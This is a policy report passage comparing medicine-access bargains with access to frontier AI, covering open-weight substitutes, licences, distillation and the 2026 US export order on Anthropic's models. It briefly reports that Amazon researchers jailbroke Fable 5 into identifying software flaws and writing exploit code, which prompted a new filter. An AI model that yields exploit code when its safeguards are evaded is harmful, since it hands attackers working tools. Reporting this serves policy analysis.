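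The US State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2026) with Malawi is one of them. Malawi must start sharing specimens and related data within seven days of an American request. The US government may pass them to up to ten American companies or other outside bodies. If one of these recipients develops a product "primarily" from Malawi's material, Malawi can request it and gets priority immediately after American domestic need, subject to available funds. The United States promises only to make its best efforts to offer Malawi a price no higher than it pays itself.

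| | Influenza framework | Pandemic Agreement (not in force) | US agreement with Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of products | About 11 percent of vaccine output secured so far | Target of 20 percent, at least half of it donated | No fixed share |
| Who receives them | The WHO, for distribution | The WHO, for distribution | Malawi, after American domestic need |
| Who makes the promise | Manufacturers, by contract | Participating manufacturers, by contract | The US government, subject to funds |

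The word "primarily" could make even this promise hard to use. Public Citizen points out that vaccine developers often combine material from several samples, so the United States could argue that no single country's material was the main source. Malawi could then only ask for consultations, because the agreement provides no court or arbitrator.

So the United States can obtain samples outside the multilateral bargain, and the companies it chooses need not promise the WHO anything. The agreement lets Malawi share the same material with others, but Malawi's participation in any multilateral system may not "prejudice" its duties to the United States. Malawi was free to refuse before it signed the agreement. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) notes that no international rule obliged states to give other countries their specimens or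 sequences.

The eleven signatories weaken collective leverage out of proportion to their number, because a company needs the virus from only one of them. The African Group speaks for 50 countries in the WHO talks, including all eleven. If an outbreak reached three of the 50 at random, the chance that at least one had signed would be about 53 percent. It would be 73 percent with five countries affected and 94 percent with ten. Real outbreaks are not random, but the signatories include the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which have both had repeated Ebola outbreaks.

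Some leverage remains because Malawi's agreement lets the US government pass specimens only to American recipients, so a European or Indian vaccine maker might still need the WHO system. That would change if the US asked Malawi to post a genetic sequence on a public database, as the agreement allows. If speed is the main concern, a duty to share within seven days is arguably better than no rule while the annex is unfinished.

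Countries that refused fared very differently. Kenya declined to sign a specimen agreement in December 2025 and still got a $1.6 billion health deal with the United States (Jerving, 2025, *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*). Zimbabwe, which had spoken for 51 African countries in the WHO talks, rejected its American deal in February 2026, partly over specimens and data. In September the United States said it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*).

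Zambia held out until October, when Washington agreed to drop the clauses on specimens and patient data. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) puts the American contribution at $1.52 billion over five years. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, and there had been concern that Washington would tie the health money to minerals. The two governments will now negotiate over minerals separately. American interest in the copper may have made Zambia's refusal safer than Zimbabwe's, though neither government has said so.

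The countries that have already signed will find it harder to follow Zambia. Public Citizen suggests they seek amendments together and share through common databases instead of sending specimens directly to the United States. But an amendment needs American consent, and under Malawi's text the database option depends on an American request. Malawi's agreement runs until February 2033, and Malawi can leave early only if the accompanying aid deal has ended.

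## Is there an AI equivalent of the generic drug?

When Brazil overrode Merck's patent, three Indian companies were ready to sell it the same pill. Indonesia had no such supplier for flu vaccine, so it had to bargain with its virus samples. A country that wants a frontier AI model is between these two cases. No legal order is likely to get it a copy of Claude or GPT, but it can download a weaker model, usually a Chinese one, and run it without anyone's permission. How much that helps depends on what the country wants the model to do and on whether developers keep releasing new models for download.

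### Why overriding a patent would not produce a model

A compulsory licence works for pills because a generic manufacturer can read the published patent, buy the pills and analyse them. The main remaining obstacle is legal, and the licence removes it.

AI developers also hold patents, but those patents aren't what keeps competitors out. Google has an American patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Its researchers described the design in a 2017 paper, and the whole industry already uses it, so a government that overrode the patent would gain little.

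A country trying to copy a frontier model would lack the weights, the know-how and the compute. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so they can't analyse them as a generic manufacturer analyses a pill. The know-how includes choosing and cleaning the training data and keeping thousands of chips working together for months, and developers publish less and less of it. Makers of mRNA vaccines also kept their methods secret, but anyone could at least obtain a vial. With the weights and enough chips, a country could run today's model but not train the next one.

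### What a government could compel

TRIPS covers secrets in Article 39, separately from patents. Members must let companies stop others from acquiring or using their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". To qualify, the information must have commercial value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights meet those conditions. The compulsory licence in Article 31 applies only to patents, and TRIPS has no counterpart for secrets.

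TRIPS does not necessarily forbid a government from ordering an AI developer to disclose its model weights. Article 39 mainly concerns dishonest competitors, and it is debatable whether a state would violate the article by ordering a transfer and paying for it. The practical obstacles are larger. The developer could leave the market rather than comply, and the US government could prohibit the transfer. Brazil would need Anthropic's cooperation to get Claude's weights, whereas it could import a generic version of Merck's drug from India without Merck's help.

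Some trade agreements restrict governments further. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from demanding a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling its software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia and Britain, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and exempts software used in critical infrastructure. Negotiators wrote both clauses before chatbots became a business, and it is unclear whether the clauses cover a model's weights, which are numbers produced by training rather than instructions that somebody wrote. If they do, Canada couldn't require Anthropic to hand over Claude's weights as a condition of selling Claude in Canada. The North American agreement lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation,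 which would allow an official to inspect a model but not to run a national service on it.

Competition law offers a better precedent for making a technology company share its secrets. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of server software the information they needed to work with Windows, and an EU court upheld the order in 2007. But Microsoft only had to disclose how other programs could connect to Windows, not the Windows source code. Even that required years of litigation and a market as large as the EU's.

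Governments have more control over what goes into a model. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Authors and publishers could not refuse, but developers would pay royalties once they earned money from their models, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. Foreign AI companies would therefore receive a licence rather than have to grant one. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, dissented because it wanted developers to be able to train for free on works whose owners had not opted out.

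The Indian plan could run into TRIPS as well. Article 13 allows exceptions to copyright only in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* argues that a blanket permission for commercial AI training fits badly with the "special cases" condition, and leaves open whether payment would satisfy the condition on unreasonable harm. The only authoritative WTO interpretation of this test dates from 2000. American publishers could object that the scheme takes away their right to refuse, while American AI companies object to paying.

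In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a non-binding resolution that also calls for compulsory payment, and for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. A government could raise money from compulsory payments, and perhaps offer lower fees in return for better access, but it would still need to obtain a model.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

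The closest AI equivalent of a generic drug is an open-weight model, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On general tests, the best of them come close to the leading American models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models.

K3 did much worse on cyber security. The British and American governments' testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it together in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, and K3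 never did. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models.

The comparison probably overstates what a foreign customer would lose by switching, because the testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards. Those safeguards stay on in the public versions, so an ordinary subscriber who asks for help with an attack, even a simulated one, may well get a refusal.

The gap can also be measured in time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. Across many kinds of task, Epoch AI found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the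 first part of 2026. The testers used different methods, so these figures don't show a clear trend.

The lag between open-weight and frontier models has no parallel in medicines. The Indian version of efavirenz did the same thing in the body as Merck's. An open-weight model is more like last year's drug, good enough for some patients and useless for others.

### The frontier premium

The difference in ability that a few months makes depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI reports that open models' four-month lag amounted to 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the best models improved twice as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points.

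*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes four possible futures based on two variables. The first is the speed of AI progress. The second is the "frontier premium", meaning how much more the leading systems can do than open-weight models and other low-cost substitutes.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
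|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the worst of these scenarios for a country without its own developer. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, American chip controls hold, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows rapidly. Washington then has the motive and the means to keep the best models from foreigners. The best hope for such a country may be to control something that the American AI industry needs.

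When the premium is small, most countries can get models that are nearly as good as the best, and a refusal from Washington matters less. It matters more how well a country uses the models and, if they are improving fast, how quickly it can adapt. Winter-Levy and co-authors caution that the two variables are linked and that the world may move from one future to another. A country can also be in different futures for different purposes. In 2026 a translation service could probably manage with an open-weight model, while an agency looking for flaws in a power grid's software had much more to lose from using a weaker model.

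### What a weaker substitute does to the price

Brazil could turn down any price from Merck above *s* + *R*/*N*, the cost of the generic plus the expected cost per patient of overriding the patent. An AI buyer has to allow for the quality it gives up as well. Let *s* be the cost of doing one task with an open-weight model, *R* the expected cost of switching and of any retaliation, and *N* the number of tasks. Let *g* be the value per task of the frontier premium, in money. The buyer should stay with the closed model as long as its price *p* satisfies

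*p* ≤ *s* + *R*/*N* + *g*

and the closed model is worth its price at all. With an exact copy, *g* is zero, which gives Brazil's formula again.

In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. The example below uses these costs with invented success rates. It assumes that a completed task is worth $100, a failed one is worth nothing, the buyer pays either way, and there is no retaliation.

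| Success rate, closed and open | Frontier premium (*g*) | Most the closed provider can charge | Buyer's loss if cut off from a $15.17 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | $0 | $6.12 | None, since switching already saves money |
| 95% and 85% | $10 | $16.12 | $0.95 |
| 90% and 50% | $40 | $46.12 | $30.95 |
| 60% and 0% | $60 | $60 | $44.83 |

The last column shows the most that the buyer should concede, per task, to keep its access. This column matters most under an export control, because the company may be willing to sell at $15.17 but its government may not let it. In the second row, the maximum concession is less than a dollar. In the last row, the open-weight model is useless, and the buyer is in the position of a health ministry before Cipla made its offer.

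Retaliation can change this quickly. If using a Chinese model brought American penalties worth $5 per task, the loss in the second row would rise from $0.95 to $5.95. Such penalties are conceivable. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the State Department has told its embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, and thinks Washington might try to organise a worldwide boycott, as it did with the telecoms company Huawei.

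But American companies use these models too. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses one for customer service. If Washington punished a Brazilian bank for using one, Brazil could repeat the complaint about double standards that it made during the anthrax scare. A full American ban would remove that argument. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes testing all models for safety and giving market access to those that pass.

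### What the licences allow

Open-weight models are free to download, but many come with conditions. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Other licences exclude certain countries or regions, much as Gilead's lenacapavir licence excludes Colombia. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not cover people or companies based in the European Union, and Tencent has released Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. BestHub describes a Chinese developer's licence that allows free use only for personal projects and non-commercial research.

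The licence that Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 has no regional limits. It restricts size and type of use instead:

- Companies that sell others direct access to AI models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".
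- Neither condition applies to internal use.

A finance ministry can therefore run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot, but a state telecoms company that wants to sell access to local businesses would almost certainly have to negotiate with the company. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly all the cloud companies that resell models already exceed it.

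Moonshot's licence makes K3 less like a generic drug, because a cloud company that needs Moonshot's agreement is closer to a drug company's licensee than to Cipla in 2001. Indian drug companies competed with each other, and the price of HIV treatment kept falling. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most at exactly Moonshot's own price. The licence may not be the only reason for the matching prices, since K3 is expensive to run and competition had barely begun. Moonshot has also become stricter, as its licence for K2 a year earlier only required large products to display the model's name.

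Contracts for hosted models usually restrict users more than licences for downloadable weights do. American developers officially bar users in China, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Databricks, an American company that hosts Moonshot's models, forbids customers from using the output to train a competing model, while Moonshot's K3 licence places no such limit on someone who downloads the weights.

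Moonshot's licence has no termination clause, but unlike the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, it doesn't promise to be irrevocable. In some countries, a company may be able to withdraw a permission it gave for free, at least from new users. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since no person wrote them. In practice, though, nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied. UK AISI treats this as a serious risk because a dangerous model would stay in circulation permanently, but it is the main attraction for a government worried about losing access.

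### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation is the nearest AI equivalent of analysing a pill to copy it. Without seeing a stronger model's weights, a developer can send it many questions and train its own model to give similar answers.

Article 39 of TRIPS, which protects trade secrets, is a weak defence against companies that use a model's output to build a competitor. Trade secret law in the United States and the EU generally lets a company take apart a product it has lawfully bought, and a model's answers are not secret from the customer who receives them. AI developers therefore rely on their contracts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this use of their models' output.

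A government could make such terms unenforceable in its own courts. The EU already voids contract clauses that stop a buyer from analysing software to make another program work with it. A similar rule for AI output would be the closest legal counterpart to a compulsory licence, because it would let local developers make a copy themselves. But OpenAI could still close an account that sends suspicious numbers of questions, whereas Merck couldn't stop a chemist from buying its pills in a pharmacy. The rule would also probably provoke the American government.

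MacCarthy writes that American authorities have accepted and amplified industry reports that Chinese developers steal AI models. Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to turn their own large models into smaller ones, but that doesn't settle whether a company may distil a competitor's model when the competitor has forbidden it.

It is harder to tell how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 lags so far behind on cyber attacks. This is only a hypothesis, but it makes sense because American developers try to block dangerous answers, and a model can't learn from answers that nobody receives.

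If much of K3's ability comes from distillation, a country that switches to it still depends indirectly on American models. If American developers found a way to stop distillation, the open-weight models would probably fall further behind, which is one of the conditions for Chokepoint World.

### Will China keep releasing weights?

James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the American cut-off of June 2026 made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is largely true of models already released, but much less true of future ones. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also more politically exposed.

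Beijing is considering how much to restrict AI exports. In July 2026 officials discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

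China's draft export controls are fairly lenient on open models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft proposes simplified licensing for open-source exports and excludes technology that is already public. Unlike the American order in June, it also excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign company that uses DeepSeek's website would therefore be outside the Chinese controls, though DeepSeek could still cut it off.

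By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public comment period ended on 15 November. A commentary in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the flow of models, but was not doing so.

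Chinese companies have their own reasons to keep releasing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that open models attract investment and talent, and that letting others run a model helps developers who lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models. If so, American chip controls have helped supply the world with open models, and a Chinese company with plenty of chips might have less reason to give its weights away. Webster doubts that Beijing would stop the releases for fear of dissidents, because it already watches its internet closely, but thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead it to do so.

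DeepSeek set its own limits on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats it must pass tests without its external safeguards and be approved by an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis shows that the model is below critical thresholds by a safety margin.

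There are good safety reasons for this, since safeguards on DeepSeek's servers don't apply once someone else has the weights. But it also makes the easiest models to release the ones that add least to what other countries can already download. The policy binds only DeepSeek, and there are other suppliers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has released the weights of some of its best ones.

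If the releases stopped, a country could keep running Kimi K3 as long as it had working chips. Its position would still get worse, because a model that is four months behind today would be 16 months behind in a year. Building a replacement would be expensive. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates that a group of allied democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to develop their own frontier models. One year of that spending, $125 billion, is more than 500 times what Brazil expected to save on efavirenz in total from 2007 to 2012.

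## Can other countries secure access to the most capable American models?

Few governments could spend $125 billion a year developing their own frontier models, and open-weight models are poor substitutes for them in some kinds of work. Most would rather keep buying from American developers and want some assurance that the supply will last, but in June 2026 they learned that they had little assurance of that.

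### The order of 12 June and its reversal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, mainly for defensive work, through its Project Glasswing programme. European institutions openly demanded access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). A South Korean telecoms company also reportedly got powerful versions.

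On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for Glasswing partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

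Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At the G7 summit in France, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An unnamed American official said that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. Ten days later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to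 their foreign employees. This restored access for British engineers at those companies but not for banks in London.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop work mid-task. The interruption did less harm than it might have, because the public had used Fable for only three days and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A sudden ban on a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would have been far worse.

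### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that concern, but says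 there was no precedent for using such grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because foreign customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. When Lutnick sent his letter, Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

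American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in its office, the law can treat that as an export to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as an export. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign competitors can use a model's answers to train models that imitate it. But the rules on transfers inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

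An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. A Just Security article on President Trump's June executive order on AI had argued that courts would immediately block a mandatory licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute. But Anthropic complied on the day it received the letter, and the whole episode lasted 18 days, far less time than most lawsuits take. Foreign governments therefore can't rely much on these legal doubts, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before it challenges an order.

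### Control without a published rule

Washington continued to influence access after the licence requirement ended on 30 June. That day, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners.

OpenAI similarly limited access to GPT-5.6, though the government had requested this rather than ordered it. On 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official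 denied that the White House approves releases.

The system is formally voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, according to S&P Global (2026). After June, few companies would want to risk refusing.

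The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of Trump, calls the result "de facto" licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion. The administration finished a framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

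Access to Mythos also came up before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc described European frustration as Washington swung between export controls and wider allied access through Glasswing, but expected little discussion of the subject at the summit. In the autumn the White House stopped developers from giving Britain's testing institute early access to their models, then relented, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph.

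As of early December, no public agreement appeared to guarantee any country access to the best American models, and no published rule appeared to set out when Washington would withhold them. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 15 November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as covering remote use of advanced chips and servers, and does not mention access to models.

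### Why Washington changed its mind

A simple inequality helps to separate the possible reasons. Let *K* be the harm that Washington expects if foreigners can use a model. Blocking them also has costs: lost sales and customers (*C*), disruption to American users (*H*), and damage to relations with allies (*D*). A government weighing only these things would keep the ban as long as

*K* > *C* + *H* + *D*

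None of these can be measured precisely, but the events of June give some idea of which ones mattered.

The best-documented change was in *K*. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks, in more than 99 percent of cases, the technique Amazon reported. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick tied the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic promised government testers early access and a large amount of computing power.

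But the promises of closer cooperation may have mattered more than the filter. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. If so, the flaw added little to what attackers could already do, and fixing it gave Washington little reason to change its mind. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but others can check its claim by testing the same models.

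The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had shared Mythos with the South Korean company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a feud over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kessler said only that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. If the Korean deal was the cause, foreign governments that try to arrange access privately with Anthropic could provoke another ban.

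The order almost immediately gave foreign competitors a selling point against American models. The day after it was issued, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that companies in any country could download and run. A leading Japanese lab advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents these releases as responses to the order, but only the marketing can have been a response, since competitive models take much longer to build. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign customers. Lutnick said the review was meant to support American leadership in AI, so he may have been considering lost sales, but his public explanation was about security.

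The domestic cost, *H*, was unusually high because Anthropic had to shut out Americans too. They were also the first to regain access, on 26 June. There is less evidence of lobbying to lift the ban. In the best-known report of lobbying, by contrast, The Wall Street Journal said that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off its products.

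Allied protest is the least supported explanation for the reversal. Washington refused Starmer's request, then exempted American organisations and left foreign ones waiting. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, but no public evidence connects his warning to the reversal. The allies got Fable back on the same day as everyone else, including countries that had not protested.

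Private diplomacy may have had effects that reporters didn't see, and the decision about Britain's testing institute suggests that allies can sometimes get a narrower concession. But in June the allies seem to have benefited mainly from a technical accident. Anthropic couldn't tell a user in Lyon from one in Ohio, so Washington couldn't shut out the French user without also shutting out the American.

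### A willing seller and an unwilling government

Brazil could have bought Merck's efavirenz at any time by paying more, and the US government defended Merck's right to charge a high price. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order, but no foreign customer could have kept access to Fable by paying more.

Threats against the seller therefore achieve less. Merck could respond to the threat of generics by cutting its price, but if a country threatened to replace Fable with a Chinese model, Anthropic could only pass the pressure on to Washington. Unlike Merck, though, Anthropic can be an ally, because it and its foreign customers both wanted clear rules and no sudden bans. Their interests still differ, because Anthropic itself chose which organisations could have the first Mythos and needs to stay on good terms with its own government.

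A contract with the developer is not enough, because Washington can still forbid the sale. Suppose a French hospital group has a contract guaranteeing access to Fable for five years, with 90 days' notice before any withdrawal. The Commerce Department is not bound by that contract. If it orders Anthropic to stop immediately, Anthropic would have to break American law to keep providing access for the 90 days.

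The hospitals could sue Anthropic in France, but contracts often excuse a supplier when the law prevents it from delivering. Even if the court awarded damages, the model would still be off, because its weights are on Anthropic's computers. A better contract could require Anthropic to pay compensation whatever the reason for the interruption. That would help a business that can put a price on downtime, but not a hospital that needs the model to defend itself against a cyber attack that week.

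### Import deals and government guarantees

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes that governments negotiate broad agreements with AI developers that cover the state's own use and set conditions for sales to local companies. The proposal predates the June order and distinguishes between higher prices, shortages and a complete cut-off.

Import deals protect best against higher prices. A government whose software works with several models can switch when one supplier becomes too expensive. Import deals also help somewhat with shortages, which could happen if developers needed their limited computing power for customers at home or for training new models. A country can't stockpile AI output like pills or oil, but it can sign contracts with suppliers in different places.

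Switching between American developers does much less to prevent a cut-off. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 percent chance of going offline this year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. If the most likely cause is a US government decision that covers both, the chance is close to 10 percent. In late June the US government was restricting the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback.

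Leicht accepts that no import deal can eliminate the risk of a cut-off, but calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. This deterrent seems weaker than it sounds, because in June Washington cut off the world for 18 days and then kept a say over who got the next models. A longer ban on older, widely used models would hurt the United States much more, so Leicht's argument may still hold for that extreme case.

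A guarantee from the American government would at least come from the party that can impose the ban. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries seek the kind of assurances they already use for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the government breaks its promise.

The consultation clause would have to bind the Commerce Department. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A promise from American diplomats could therefore fail because Commerce didn't consult them before sending a letter. Governments also commonly reserve the right to set aside trade commitments for national security, the reason Commerce gave in June. Unless breaking the guarantee carried a penalty that Washington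 wanted to avoid, it would mostly give other countries a faster way to object.

Such promises also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a large AI partnership. That may have been a good deal for a country that wanted American chips. But a country that gives up Chinese technology in return for a guarantee loses its best alternative if Washington breaks that guarantee. Britain, a much closer ally, signed a technology agreement with the United States that Leicht thought was a step in the right direction, but the agreement had stalled even before June.

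### Running models on domestic computers

Woodward and Rogoyski treat access guarantees as one part of a broader strategy. They also recommend domestic computers to run models, open-weight models as fallbacks, regional pooling, training for skilled staff, and ordinary cyber security. Their cost estimates are rough but far below the cost of developing frontier models.

| What the country pays for | Estimated cost | What it protects against |
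|---|---|---|
| Computers at home for running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign hosted model |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Lack of commercial interest in local needs |
| Staff and facilities for testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

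A government needs to have its fallback ready before a cut-off. It should store the weights of open-weight models at home, because a foreign website that offers them can close too, and it should regularly practise switching to them. It also needs enough hardware to run them. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 advanced chips for Kimi K3.

The value of a fallback depends on how well it does the job. The table below uses the previous section's invented success rates and its task costs of $15.17 for the closed model and $6.12 for the open one. It covers a hypothetical organisation that runs 10,000 tasks a day, each worth $100 if successful, and loses access to its closed model for 18 days.

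| Success rate, closed and open | Loss with no fallback | Loss with a working fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | $14.4 million | $0.2 million |
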